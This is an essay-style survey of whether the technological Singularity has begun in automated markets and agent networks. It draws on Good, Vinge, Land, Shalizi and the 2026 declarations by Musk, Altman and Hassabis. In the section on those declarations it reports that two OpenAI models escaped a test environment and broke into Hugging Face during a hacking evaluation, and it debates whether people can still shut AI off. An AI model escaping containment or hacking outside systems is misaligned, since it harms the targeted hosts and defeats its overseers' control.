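# Whether the Singularity Has Already Begun in Global Networks and Automated Transactions

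## The claim and the argument behind it

The technological Singularity is a point or period in which technological change escapes human prediction or control. Most writers on the subject place it in the future, after someone builds a machine more intelligent than any human. A smaller, more scattered group thinks it has already started. They point to stock markets where programs trade with each other, computer networks that bill, ship and reorder goods without a person approving each step, and AI systems that have recently begun to buy and sell for their owners. They argue that these form a single process that runs faster than people can follow, drives its own growth and is no longer under anyone's control.

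An episode in online bookselling shows the kind of thing they mean. In the spring of 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he kept reloading the page until he worked out the rule. Once a day one bookseller's software set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, just low enough to undercut it. Some hours later the rival's software reset its price to 1.270589 times that figure. Eisen suspected that the second seller did not own the book and planned, if an order came in, to buy the first seller's copy and resell it at a profit.

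Each rule makes some commercial sense on its own. Together they multiply the price every day by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, which doubles it roughly every three days. At that rate a $135 book passes $23 million in a little over seven weeks. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Somebody then noticed, and the first seller's price dropped to $106.23 the next day. The second seller's price soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times the first seller's.

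The booksellers' example illustrates most of the terms the larger argument needs. An algorithm is a list of exact steps for a computer to carry out, such as "find the rival's price and multiply it by 0.9983". A network is a set of computers linked so that one's output can become another's input. Positive feedback is a loop in which a change produces more change in the same direction, as when each bookseller's price rise led to a rise in the other's. Negative feedback works against change. A thermostat, for example, keeps the temperature of a room near one value by switching the heating off when the room gets too warm. A runaway process is one driven by positive feedback with nothing inside or outside holding it back, as when the price of the fly book kept rising until a person looked at it.

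Newer software is much less rigid than those two programs, which did nothing but multiply. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, whereas older programs followed rules that somebody had written out. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision, often using other software. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that the AI company set up in December 2025 for agents built on its model Claude. Sixty-nine employees, each with $100 to spend, told Claude in short interviews what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted it to bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English on the office chat system, and nobody could step in once trading had begun. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee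 a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people, without knowing it, had a weaker model acting for them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair. This was a pilot with volunteers from one company, and people were shut out only by Anthropic's choice. Still, the result suggests that people may not notice a loss of two or three dollars on each deal, even though they would notice a book priced at $23 million.

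### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article for the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about how technology and the way people live were changing faster and faster. The trend seemed to point to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well-behaved, as with 1/x at zero. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, so von Neumann's exact words are unknown, and the summary does not mention intelligent machines.

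In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea back to a text Good wrote in 1959.

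Good's explosion happens inside a machine, or a line of machines, and at first sight has little to do with networks. But Good (1962) had already seen that the boundary was loose. If several machines communicated tightly enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". (He hoped there would in the end be only one, under the United Nations, for fear that several would come into conflict.)

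It was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who gave networks a place of their own. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to an intelligence greater than the human one:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
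- biological improvement of the human brain.

He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Of the projects he discussed for strengthening human intelligence with machines, he thought the use of the Internet as a joint tool of people and computers was moving fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He pointed to the computer systems of the day, which he believed would have collapsed under their own complexity if the people who maintained them had not been able to ask one another for help on Usenet, an early discussion network.

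People who look for the Singularity in networks can therefore trace the idea to Vinge, but his account also makes their claim harder to defend. All four of his routes end in superhuman intelligence, which he called "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. Anyone who sees the Singularity in today's markets and networks must either show that these amount to such an intelligence, as believers in a "global brain" maintain, or drop Vinge's condition.

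### The argument in six premises

Most versions of the claim take the second course. Set out in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Machines now carry out exchanges at a scale and speed that shut people out.
2. Their interactions produce behaviour of the whole that nobody designed.
3. This behaviour passes from machine to machine and evolves, so that it forms a techno-culture: patterns that persist and change without people directing them.
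4. The process feeds on itself.
5. People can no longer steer or stop it.
6. A self-feeding process beyond human control is what "the Singularity" means.

Therefore the Singularity has begun.

No single text states all six premises. The list is a reconstruction from writers who were often arguing about something else. The closest to a complete statement is *The Singularity is Near* (2026), a short blog post that shares its title with Ray Kurzweil's much longer book. It suggests that humanity has crossed "a practical singularity" because AI agents are now cheap and useful enough to spread over the Internet faster than any institution can contain them. The agents call one another, compete for computing power, adopt one another's methods and settle into niches, and there is "no master switch". The post briefly touches on premises 1, 2, 3 and 5, but as a suspicion rather than a finding.

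The economist W. Brian Arthur is a more considered source for the first premise. In McKinsey Quarterly in 2011, he described a "second economy" of digital processes that query, update and trigger one another alongside the physical economy. It is full of automated transactions, which are exchanges of money, goods, data or services that software completes without a person approving them. In a 2017 follow-up, excerpted on the Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur*, he added that intelligence had moved out of workers' brains into "the conversation among intelligent algorithms". *Michael Driscoll on the Arrival of the Data Singularity* (2010), a post on the finance blog The Reformed Broker, had already said more bluntly that the machines are talking and people are "being left out of the conversation". Arthur's wording is milder than premise 1, since he called the second economy autonomous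 only in the sense that people may design it but are not directly involved in running it. The owner of a vending machine is not directly involved in each sale either, but is not shut out. Arthur's account therefore supports the premise only if one adds a claim about speed.

The evidence on speed, and with it the second premise, comes from Neil Johnson and colleagues. Their *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) analyses 18,520 sharp moves in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than a second and a half. Such events are now called mini flash crashes, even when the price jumps upwards. Johnson and colleagues argue that below the limit of human reaction time the market changes abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone, and that the crashes and spikes come from the way the programs interact. If they are right, no single program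 produces the behaviour. However, a simpler cause may explain much of it. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found that liquidity, roughly how easily a share can be traded without moving its price, plays the dominant part in causing these events.

Premise 3 is harder to source. The psychologist Susan Blackmore has argued for a version of it, and the blog post describes another, in which agents "inherit workflows." UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future* reports on academic work in which Martin Hilbert and two evolutionary biologists compare human reliance on technology to the great transitions in evolution, when life forms merged into a new organism. This comparison supports the premise only indirectly, because it concerns people merging with their machines rather than habits spreading among machines without people taking part.

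The main source for the fourth premise is the philosopher Nick Land. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) describes capitalism as a circuit in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". More trade pays for more machinery, which makes more trade possible. Good's intelligence explosion is also a self-reinforcing loop, but it consists of designers building better designers. Evidence for one loop is not automatically evidence for the other, and writers who say that "the process" feeds on itself do not always specify which loop they mean.

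Two separate arguments support premise 5. The first is about speed. According to Henrichs and colleagues, algorithmic and high-frequency trading (fully automated trading in which profit depends on reacting within millionths or thousandths of a second) make it "extremely difficult to intervene" and steady a market. The second, from Vinge, is about competition. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first.

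Neither argument is enough alone. The argument from speed shows that nobody can intervene in a crash that lasts half a second, but it leaves open whether somebody could have slowed the market down the week before. Johnson and colleagues conclude that because markets have no real-time controller, safety depends on choosing the trading rules well. Vinge's argument is meant to rule out such advance control by showing that rivals will not agree to slow down. This is a claim about how people and governments behave, and one treaty or regulation that holds would count against it.

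The last premise is a definition, half of which appears in Vinge, who wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Popular usage is close to it. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, on the two executives' 2026 declarations, defines the singularity as a point beyond which people can neither predict nor control how technology develops. That definition leaves out superhuman intelligence, though the article later treats human-level AI as the likely trigger.

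### Which premises carry the weight

The conclusion follows from premises 4, 5 and 6 alone. If a process feeds on itself, nobody can steer or stop it, and "Singularity" means a process of this kind, then the Singularity has begun, whether or not the claims about share prices and machine culture are true. The first three premises identify the process and support premises 4 and 5.

Premise 3 is the easiest to give up. Even if machines had nothing worth calling a culture, Land's loop of trade and machinery would continue. The argument would lose only one explanation of how the process could improve without anyone improving it. Losing premise 2 would do more damage. If people had designed everything that networks of machines do, the designers would presumably know how to stop them. Premise 5 would then have to rest on Vinge's competition between rivals, who might understand their machines perfectly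 and still not dare to switch them off.

Someone who rejects premise 1, the claim about speed and scale, can still argue that the Singularity has already begun, but the argument is then about markets and bureaucracies. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), places the Singularity in the industrial revolution, before any transaction took place in a millisecond. In a view like this, automated transactions are at most a late development.

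By contrast, the argument fails if either premise 4 or premise 5 is false. These two premises are also independent of each other. Nobody can stop the tides, for example, but the tides do not reinforce themselves. The price of the fly book did rise in a self-reinforcing way, by 27% a day, yet a bookseller ended the rise in a moment. A defender of the claim therefore needs separate evidence for rapid growth and for loss of control.

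The first five premises can all be true even if premise 6 is false. Vinge would have rejected premise 6, because he thought a runaway process without a superhuman mind was not a singularity. But people who had lost control of their markets and machines would be no better off if "singularity" were the wrong word for what had happened.

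## What "the Singularity" means and what would count as its beginning

Premise 6 defines the Singularity as a self-feeding process beyond human control. Taken literally, this definition also covers hurricanes, in which warm seawater evaporates and feeds the storm, the stronger winds make more water evaporate, and nobody can control the result. The definition therefore needs to specify at least that the process is technological and that it keeps going, since a hurricane dies out soon after it reaches land. Even with these additions, it combines popular usage with Good's intelligence explosion but leaves out the intelligence. Other writers use the word in at least five different ways, and evidence that would settle the question under one definition is often irrelevant under another.

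The weather and the stock market are useful tests for a definition of the Singularity, because both are hard to predict and no one controls either. A definition that counts the weather as a Singularity is too loose. The stock market is a harder case, since some people believe it is part of the Singularity. If it is, the reason should be a change in the market, such as faster trading, since share prices have always been hard to predict.

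### Five meanings of the word

Good's intelligence explosion is the strictest of the five. It would begin when each generation of AI systems did more of the work of building the next, with less help from people, and the next came out better or sooner as a result. Some help from machines is not enough. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers since the first compilers (programs that translate written code into instructions for a machine). He does think that a point at which AI mainly improves itself is "slowly arriving". The weather does not qualify, because it does not design anything. The stock market does not qualify either, although trading profits pay for better trading programs.

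The Singularity can also mean a limit of prediction, a sense that goes back to von Neumann's remark. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* compares this limit to one in physics. The equations that describe spacetime stop making sense at the centre of a black hole, and superhuman intelligence would likewise force people to discard their old models of the world. In this sense, the Singularity would begin when forecasts that used to work stopped working.

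Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who came up with smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically), thought this definition was far too easy to meet. He argued that the stock market and most weather are unpredictable every day, so by this standard they have always been singularities. He added that futurists have a poor record of prediction, so a future that nobody can foresee would not clearly be new.

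The weather and share prices are arguably unpredictable only in their details. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next spring, but it will not be 60°C. Investors cannot predict next month's share prices, but they have a fair idea of what shares return over several decades and how often they crash. Vinge had in mind an event after which people could not state even the range of possible outcomes, which included their own extinction. This narrower definition excludes the weather and the ordinary behaviour of markets.

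It does not fully answer Szabo's objection, because changes in kind have surprised people before. Hardly anyone in the 1440s could have imagined a society in which most people could read. The best evidence for a Singularity in this sense would be that informed people could once describe the world twenty years ahead in rough outline but can now do so only two or three years ahead, and one astonishing year would not be enough to show this.

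A third meaning, accelerating change, is usually associated with Ray Kurzweil. In his book, the Singularity is a period in which technology changes so fast that it permanently transforms human life. According to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026), Kurzweil also sees it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence merge, which he expects by 2045.

Acceleration is a poor sign that the Singularity has begun, because most of the curves used to show it are exponential, meaning that the quantity doubles in a fixed time. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from anywhere on such a curve the way ahead looks "impossibly steep" and the way behind "irrelevantly flat". Suppose computing power doubles every two years. Ten years ago it was a thirty-second of today's level, and in ten years it will be thirty-two times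 today's level. Someone on the same curve in 1980 or 2080 would find the same two ratios. The bend in a chart of exponential growth comes from the chart's scale and moves if more years are drawn, so the impression of being at a turning point isn't evidence that one has arrived.

Unlike the weather, share prices have grown roughly exponentially over the long run. But if exponential growth were enough to mark the start of the Singularity, every year in the market's history would qualify equally. Identifying a start therefore requires choosing a threshold, such as the merger of people with AI that Kurzweil describes, which has not happened.

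In the fourth meaning, which is the closest to the mathematical one, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the growth curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Seth's objection does not apply here, since the length of the latest doubling shows how far along the curve one is. The price of the fly book would not have qualified, because its doubling time never changed. In practice nothing physical becomes infinite, and Szabo expected every such curve to flatten eventually, because there is only so much matter to compute with. But one could observe a long series of shrinking doubling times. The weather shows no such series, while share prices in a bubble may show a few shrinking doubling times before they crash, which is a reason to distrust a short series.

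Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, defines a social singularity as a break in the life of a society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. People act as though the technological singularity were already under way or bound to arrive, and their actions change the technology's course. One of Jedlička's illustrations is the bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. To count as a social singularity, the reaction would have to be strong enough to redirect how companies develop and use AI, or how governments regulate it, so protest or slow regulation would not be enough.

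The weather fails this test because a forecast does not change a storm. The stock market at least has the right mechanism, since expecting a crash can cause one. It would be part of a social singularity if expectations about superhuman AI moved it. This is plausible, as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that the market and the economy increasingly rely on massive spending on AI. There is also some political evidence in an order President Trump signed in June 2026, which asks AI companies to share their products with the government for evaluation before a wider release. But a request is a small redirection, and worry about what existing models can do, such as breaking into computers, may explain it just as well.

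Jedlička's meaning could also undermine premise 5 of the six-premise argument, which holds that people can no longer stop the technological singularity. A social singularity might stop it from ever occurring, and if people did stop it, the premise would be false.

### Begun, irreversible or complete

Someone who says the Singularity is here may mean that it has begun, that it has passed the point of no return, or that it has already happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose remarks to Business Insider appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, likened the Singularity to falling into a black hole, which helps to distinguish these meanings. Nothing, not even light, can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon. Travellers who "glide over" this boundary are cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, but everything seems the same to them as before.

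In a black hole, the horizon and the singularity are different places. A traveller who is still outside the horizon can fire the engines and leave. Past the horizon, escape is impossible, though nothing dramatic need have happened yet and the singularity is still further in. Saying that the technological Singularity has begun means that the process is running, while saying that it has passed the point of no return means that nothing people could do would stop it. Measurements of growth could support the first claim but can't establish the second. The argument in six premises concludes only that the Singularity has begun, but premise 5 is a claim about no return, so its defenders have to support that claim too.

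If crossing the threshold looks like nothing from the inside, as in Bostrom's comparison to an event horizon, then life going on as usual is no evidence against it, and nothing an AI executive has seen from the inside is evidence for it. The comparison is imperfect because an event horizon's location doesn't depend on what the traveller wants, while a technological point of no return depends on what people are able and willing to do. People can test whether they have passed such a point, at least in part, by trying to stop something.

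Bostrom is fairly cautious about today's AI. He sees the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but says that current systems cannot keep learning as they work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. In the black hole analogy, this puts the traveller on the way in, but the traveller may not have reached the horizon yet.

### The declarations of 2026

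Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, made the claim first that year and has repeated it most often. In a podcast released on 6 January, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that the world had entered the singularity. Musk had recorded it in December 2025, according to Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026). LaPresse (2026) reports that he described the singularity as a point of no return, similar to an event horizon, and said that AI was growing exponentially because of better algorithms, chips and data. Electrek (2026) quotes him as saying early in the year that "we have entered the Singularity" and that "2026 is the year of the Singularity".

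Musk later applied the word to Moltbook, a new social network on which AI agents posted and replied to one another. On 30 January Bill Lee, a BitGo board member, reacted to the network with "We're in the singularity", and Musk answered "Yeah." The next day Musk called it "Just the very early stages of the singularity". This does not strictly contradict the podcast, since one can be past the horizon and still at an early stage of the fall, but Musk did not explain how the two fit together.

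Of these declarations, only the one about Moltbook relied on evidence of machines dealing with one another, as the network version of the claim requires. It is not a strong case. Ma notes that people may have written some of the most sensational posts, or prompted their bots to write them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose comments Musk was answering, doubted that the agents were forming anything coordinated, but he did see "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale".

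Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used a more cautious image when he closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview a few hours later, he told Semafor (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*) that the term, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". That is not one of the five meanings, and it is so loose that it would be hard to prove wrong. He was more specific about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, which he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) could arrive in four years or sooner. In conversation at Stanford, he presented the foothills remark as a judgement that people would make later: "Ten years from now, I think we'll realize" that this is where they stood (Stanford Graduate School of Business,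 2026). Seth likewise thinks that people could identify the singularity only in hindsight.

In the summer, Musk declared on X that the singularity had arrived. Live Science describes a post in which he pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. According to The Week, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same claim a few weeks later. "We’re now, like, in the singularity," he said in an episode of the podcast Relentless released on Saturday 25 July. He added that this was the moment he and others used to talk about at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be hugely positive for the world.

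Altman spoke days after OpenAI had disclosed that, during a test of their hacking skills, two of its models had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News explained the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and may become hard to control, but Altman's quoted words include no definition. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) warns against reading the remark as a claim that OpenAI has built AGI. It also notes that Altman had already written in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon. If so, his 2026 statement was less of a milestone than the headlines suggested.

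Musk made his latest declaration on 22 November, two days after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* gives it as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Here "the Singularity" means something close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, and Musk says it has already happened, whereas in January he had said it was in its very early stages.

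The speakers have money at stake. LaPresse tied the January podcast to the close of a $20 billion funding round for xAI. Electrek points out that in 2024 Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. That record is a good reason to give his dates little weight, but neither it nor the speakers' financial interest rules out that the Singularity has begun.

### The sceptics' tests and what has happened since

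The Week reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of a singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". As reported, his remark includes no definition or test, so it is as hard to assess as Altman's claim. Self-interest does not obviously explain the remark, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose leaders make such claims.

The psychologist Gary Marcus published a fuller reply soon after Altman's podcast, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the word, then goes through several definitions and argues that none has been met. He argues that people have not merged with AI and can still see some way into the future. There is no age of abundance, he says, and employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. He thinks people could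 shut AI off if they wanted to, and that mainly greed stops them. As evidence that Good's machine does not exist yet, he points to ten tasks he had earlier drawn up for a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI could do no more than two.

The rehiring is weak evidence, because it suggests that AI could not yet do those jobs well or cheaply enough, but a self-feeding process could be under way long before AI replaced office workers. The ten tasks are a better test, at least of Good's meaning. Live Science names three of them: writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize. It also gives a score from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that measures whether an AI system can teach itself a new skill. On 24 July the best model reached 30.2%, while people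 score close to 100%.

Those results describe AI as it was in July. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the greatest open problem in their subject. Computers have since checked the proof. Telling the Future also reports OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis compares well with most work that wins one. Marcus's count of two probably needs revising, even allowing for Alpöge's part in the work.

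Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with Musk in a reply on 22 November, which NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* prints in full. He wrote that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere and in all conditions, even though Musk has billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot can come close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence." Readers objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying customers.

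LeCun has a point against the claim that superintelligence has arrived, since Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity, not only mathematics. But his reply does not rule out that an intelligence explosion has begun. Good's argument for an explosion depends only on a machine's ability to design machines, and a system that drives very badly might still be very good at that. The Riemann proof does not show that an explosion has begun either, because proving a theorem is not the same as designing a better machine.

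Hassabis has proposed the Einstein test, which requires more than solving hard problems. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* describes it as training a model only on what people knew in 1901 and seeing whether it comes up with the ideas Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity. The Riemann proof does not pass this test because Riemann had stated exactly what to prove, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which assumptions about space and time to give up.

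All these tests measure intelligence, which premise 6 leaves out. The two booksellers' programs could neither drive nor prove theorems, but their price still went out of control. The relevant reply to premise 6 is Marcus's remark that people can still shut AI off. He supports it with the Hugging Face break-in, where a person at OpenAI started the test and a physical firewall would have prevented the escape. That is a fair point about one company's experiment. It is much less clear who would shut the machines off when thousands of rival owners run them for profit, which is the situation that people who look for the Singularity in markets have in mind.

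## Markets as the machine: the arguments of Land and Shalizi

Nick Land and Cosma Shalizi both concluded that the Singularity does not need a thinking computer. In their view, the market is already the machine, with people among its parts, and it was running long before anyone built a computer. They reached this view by thinking about pressures such as competition. A company that turns down a cheaper machine, for example, tends to lose customers to a rival that buys it. Its owners can refuse only until their money runs out, and the rival's owners face the same pressure. Land thinks the market is still speeding up and welcomes this, while Shalizi thinks the Singularity is already over.

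The idea of a machine with people for parts is older than Land or Shalizi. *#ACCELERATE#*, a 2014 anthology edited by Mackay and Avanessian, begins with Karl Marx's 1858 notes on factory machinery. A craftsman uses a tool, but in an automatic factory the machinery sets the pace, and Marx called the worker a "conscious organ" of it. In the 1970s the French writer Jacques Camatte went further, arguing that capital had become independent of human will and that workers could no longer overthrow it, so they could only abandon industrial production. Land shares most of this diagnosis but takes capital's side.

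### "Meltdown"

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998. He gave "Meltdown" there as a talk in May 1994, and it is now collected in his *Fanged Noumena*. The text mixes philosophy with the language of science fiction, and it is often hard to tell a claim from an image. The opening is fairly clear, though: "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity". Land writes in the present tense but dates the capture to the Renaissance, five centuries ago, when ocean voyages and new habits of calculation combined with a market that was turning more and more things into goods for sale. Techno-capital is his name for technology and capital as a single self-reinforcing process. As it speeds up, social order crumbles, "markets learn to manufacture intelligence", and governments try to take control.

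Land then lists ten dates: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. He attaches no events to them. The gaps are 256 years, 128, 64 and so on down to a single year, each exactly half the one before. Gaps that halve in this way add up to a finite total:

256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + … = 512

The series therefore converges on 2012, however many dates are added before it. Growth of this kind becomes infinite at a definite moment, which is the most literal sense of "singularity". Land added that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

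Land's dates are spaced by exact powers of two, which is a reason to distrust them. Nobody looking for turning points in history would find such regular spacing, so Land must have chosen the rule first and derived the dates from it. The dates illustrate an accelerating history but are not evidence that history has accelerated. The meltdown they predicted for 2012 also did not happen.

"Meltdown" also describes a process that was already running and would lead to the end point Land predicted. Only the prediction failed, and a defender can drop the date and still hold that the process is under way, as Land himself did.

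### How the loop works

Land described the mechanism more soberly in *Teleoplexy* (2014) and in his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, the view that the radical response to capitalism is to speed it up rather than resist it.

The mechanism starts with saving. Land borrows from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk the idea that production with capital is "roundabout". Someone who catches fish by hand can eat a little less for a week while making a net. The net catches more fish than bare hands did, so the next sacrifice is easier, and the surplus can feed someone who builds a boat. Land describes this as a "diversion of resources from immediate consumption into the enhancement of productive apparatus". Because saving and toolmaking are the same act here, he concludes that economics and technology are barely separate subjects, and he combines the two words as "techonomic".

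Saving alone would not make growth speed up, because a second net adds less than the first and a tenth may add nothing. In Land's account, trade keeps the process going because commerce and industry are "cross-excited". A mill that can weave cloth for a million people is no use to a village of five hundred, but it pays if a railway connects it to a million customers. The railway charges to carry the mill's cheap cloth and spends the money on more track, which connects other mills to customers.

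This loop has no set point, the value that a control system is designed to maintain. A thermostat has one, and so does the governor that keeps a steam engine turning at a steady speed. Investors as a group never decide that they have enough cloth or profit. "It grows in order to grow", Land writes, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master". He took the contrast from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used the term deterritorialization for capitalism's tendency to break out of every fixed arrangement. But a process without a set point can still have a limit, just as a forest fire goes out when the wood is gone.

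Land's boldest claim is that market competition produces intelligence. Competition rewards whoever solves a production problem more cheaply, so money flows first to better-organized firms, then to machines that calculate, and eventually to machines that think. Land also regards the market as already a kind of intelligence, an idea that *Marx and the Austrian School*, an essay on a personal website, traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek pointed out that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of people use less of it, though few of them know what caused the shortage. The market in effect calculates who can best do without tin, which no single person has the facts to do.

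Land has an answer to Vinge, who held that nothing counts as the Singularity without superhuman intelligence. I. J. Good's argument is harder to answer in this way. A price can reflect what thousands of people know about tin, but it cannot design a machine. The people and computers in the market do the designing, so any intelligence explosion would have to happen in them. In *Capitalism as Singularity*, vincentl3 introduces a podcast on why the technological Singularity has already happened. One reader agrees with almost all of it but wonders why, "after a certain point", anyone should use the word "intelligence" at all.

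"Teleoplexy" is Land's word for the direction such a loop acquires. Simon O'Sullivan, reviewing the anthology in which the essay appeared, glosses it as self-reinforcing "cybernetic intensification". At first, a net is a means of catching fish. Inside the loop, fish matter mainly because selling them pays for better nets, so the means has become the end. This can happen without anyone intending it, because fishermen who reinvest outgrow those who don't.

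### Hyperstition

In the 1990s Land and a group of colleagues at Warwick coined the word "hyperstition" for an idea that helps to make itself true. Unlike a superstition, which is simply a false belief, a hyperstition may start out as a false story or forecast that people then bring about by acting on it. Finance depends largely on such ideas. If enough investors believe that a new company will dominate its market, they give it the money to do so. Belief in growth then helps to cause growth, which makes culture part of the feedback loop.

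Land's own vocabulary may be an example of hyperstition. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* reports that in 1993 he described capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of mankind. Taken literally, this would require causes to come after their effects, but as hyperstition it requires only that people act now on a picture of the future. Three decades later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in which he credits Land with the idea of a techno-capital machine and says he wants its "upward spiral" to continue forever. Andreessen's firm finances AI companies, so Land's language may have helped attract funding for what it described. The effect was probably small, since investors had plenty of other reasons to invest in AI.

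Hyperstition resembles Jedlička's "social singularity", except that Jedlička allowed for expectations that prevent a Singularity, while nearly all of Land's examples push toward one. The concept also makes Land's forecasts hard to judge, because if a forecast was partly an attempt to bring something about, its failure can always be explained as a failed attempt rather than a mistake.

### Objections and replies

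Some of the best criticism of Land comes from people who took him seriously. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, wanted to turn acceleration against capitalism, and objected that Land "confuses speed with acceleration". By acceleration, Williams means reaching something new, not just doing the old thing faster. A program that buys a share in a millionth of a second does the same thing as a broker with a telephone, only much faster. Williams thought that capitalism moved fast within fixed limits and could offer, at best, "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". He added that capitalism restores old customs as readily as it dissolves them. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, for example, freed markets while praising Victorian family values.

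The complaint about gadgets no longer holds. Claude, the AI model with which Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, is more than an improved gadget. Williams's point about limits still holds, because the companies that build such systems have to earn a return for their investors. Land could reply that capitalism keeps changing its own rules. *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital* links the word "techonomic" to games in which players rewrite the rules as they play, and limited liability and patents were once new rules of this kind. But the rule that capital must grow has never changed, and Land would not want it to, because what he most admires is accumulation for its own sake, which Williams finds mind-numbing.

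Williams also reports an objection from the philosopher Reza Negarestani. Land's loop depends on computation, which works in separate steps and rounds every quantity. In a system like the weather, tiny rounding errors grow until the forecast is worthless, so Negarestani argues that a process built on algorithms should never be able to master a continuous world. The objection is weaker than it seems. Rounding limits how far ahead a computer can predict, but human brains also measure the world with finite precision, and a trading firm only has to predict slightly further ahead than its competitors.

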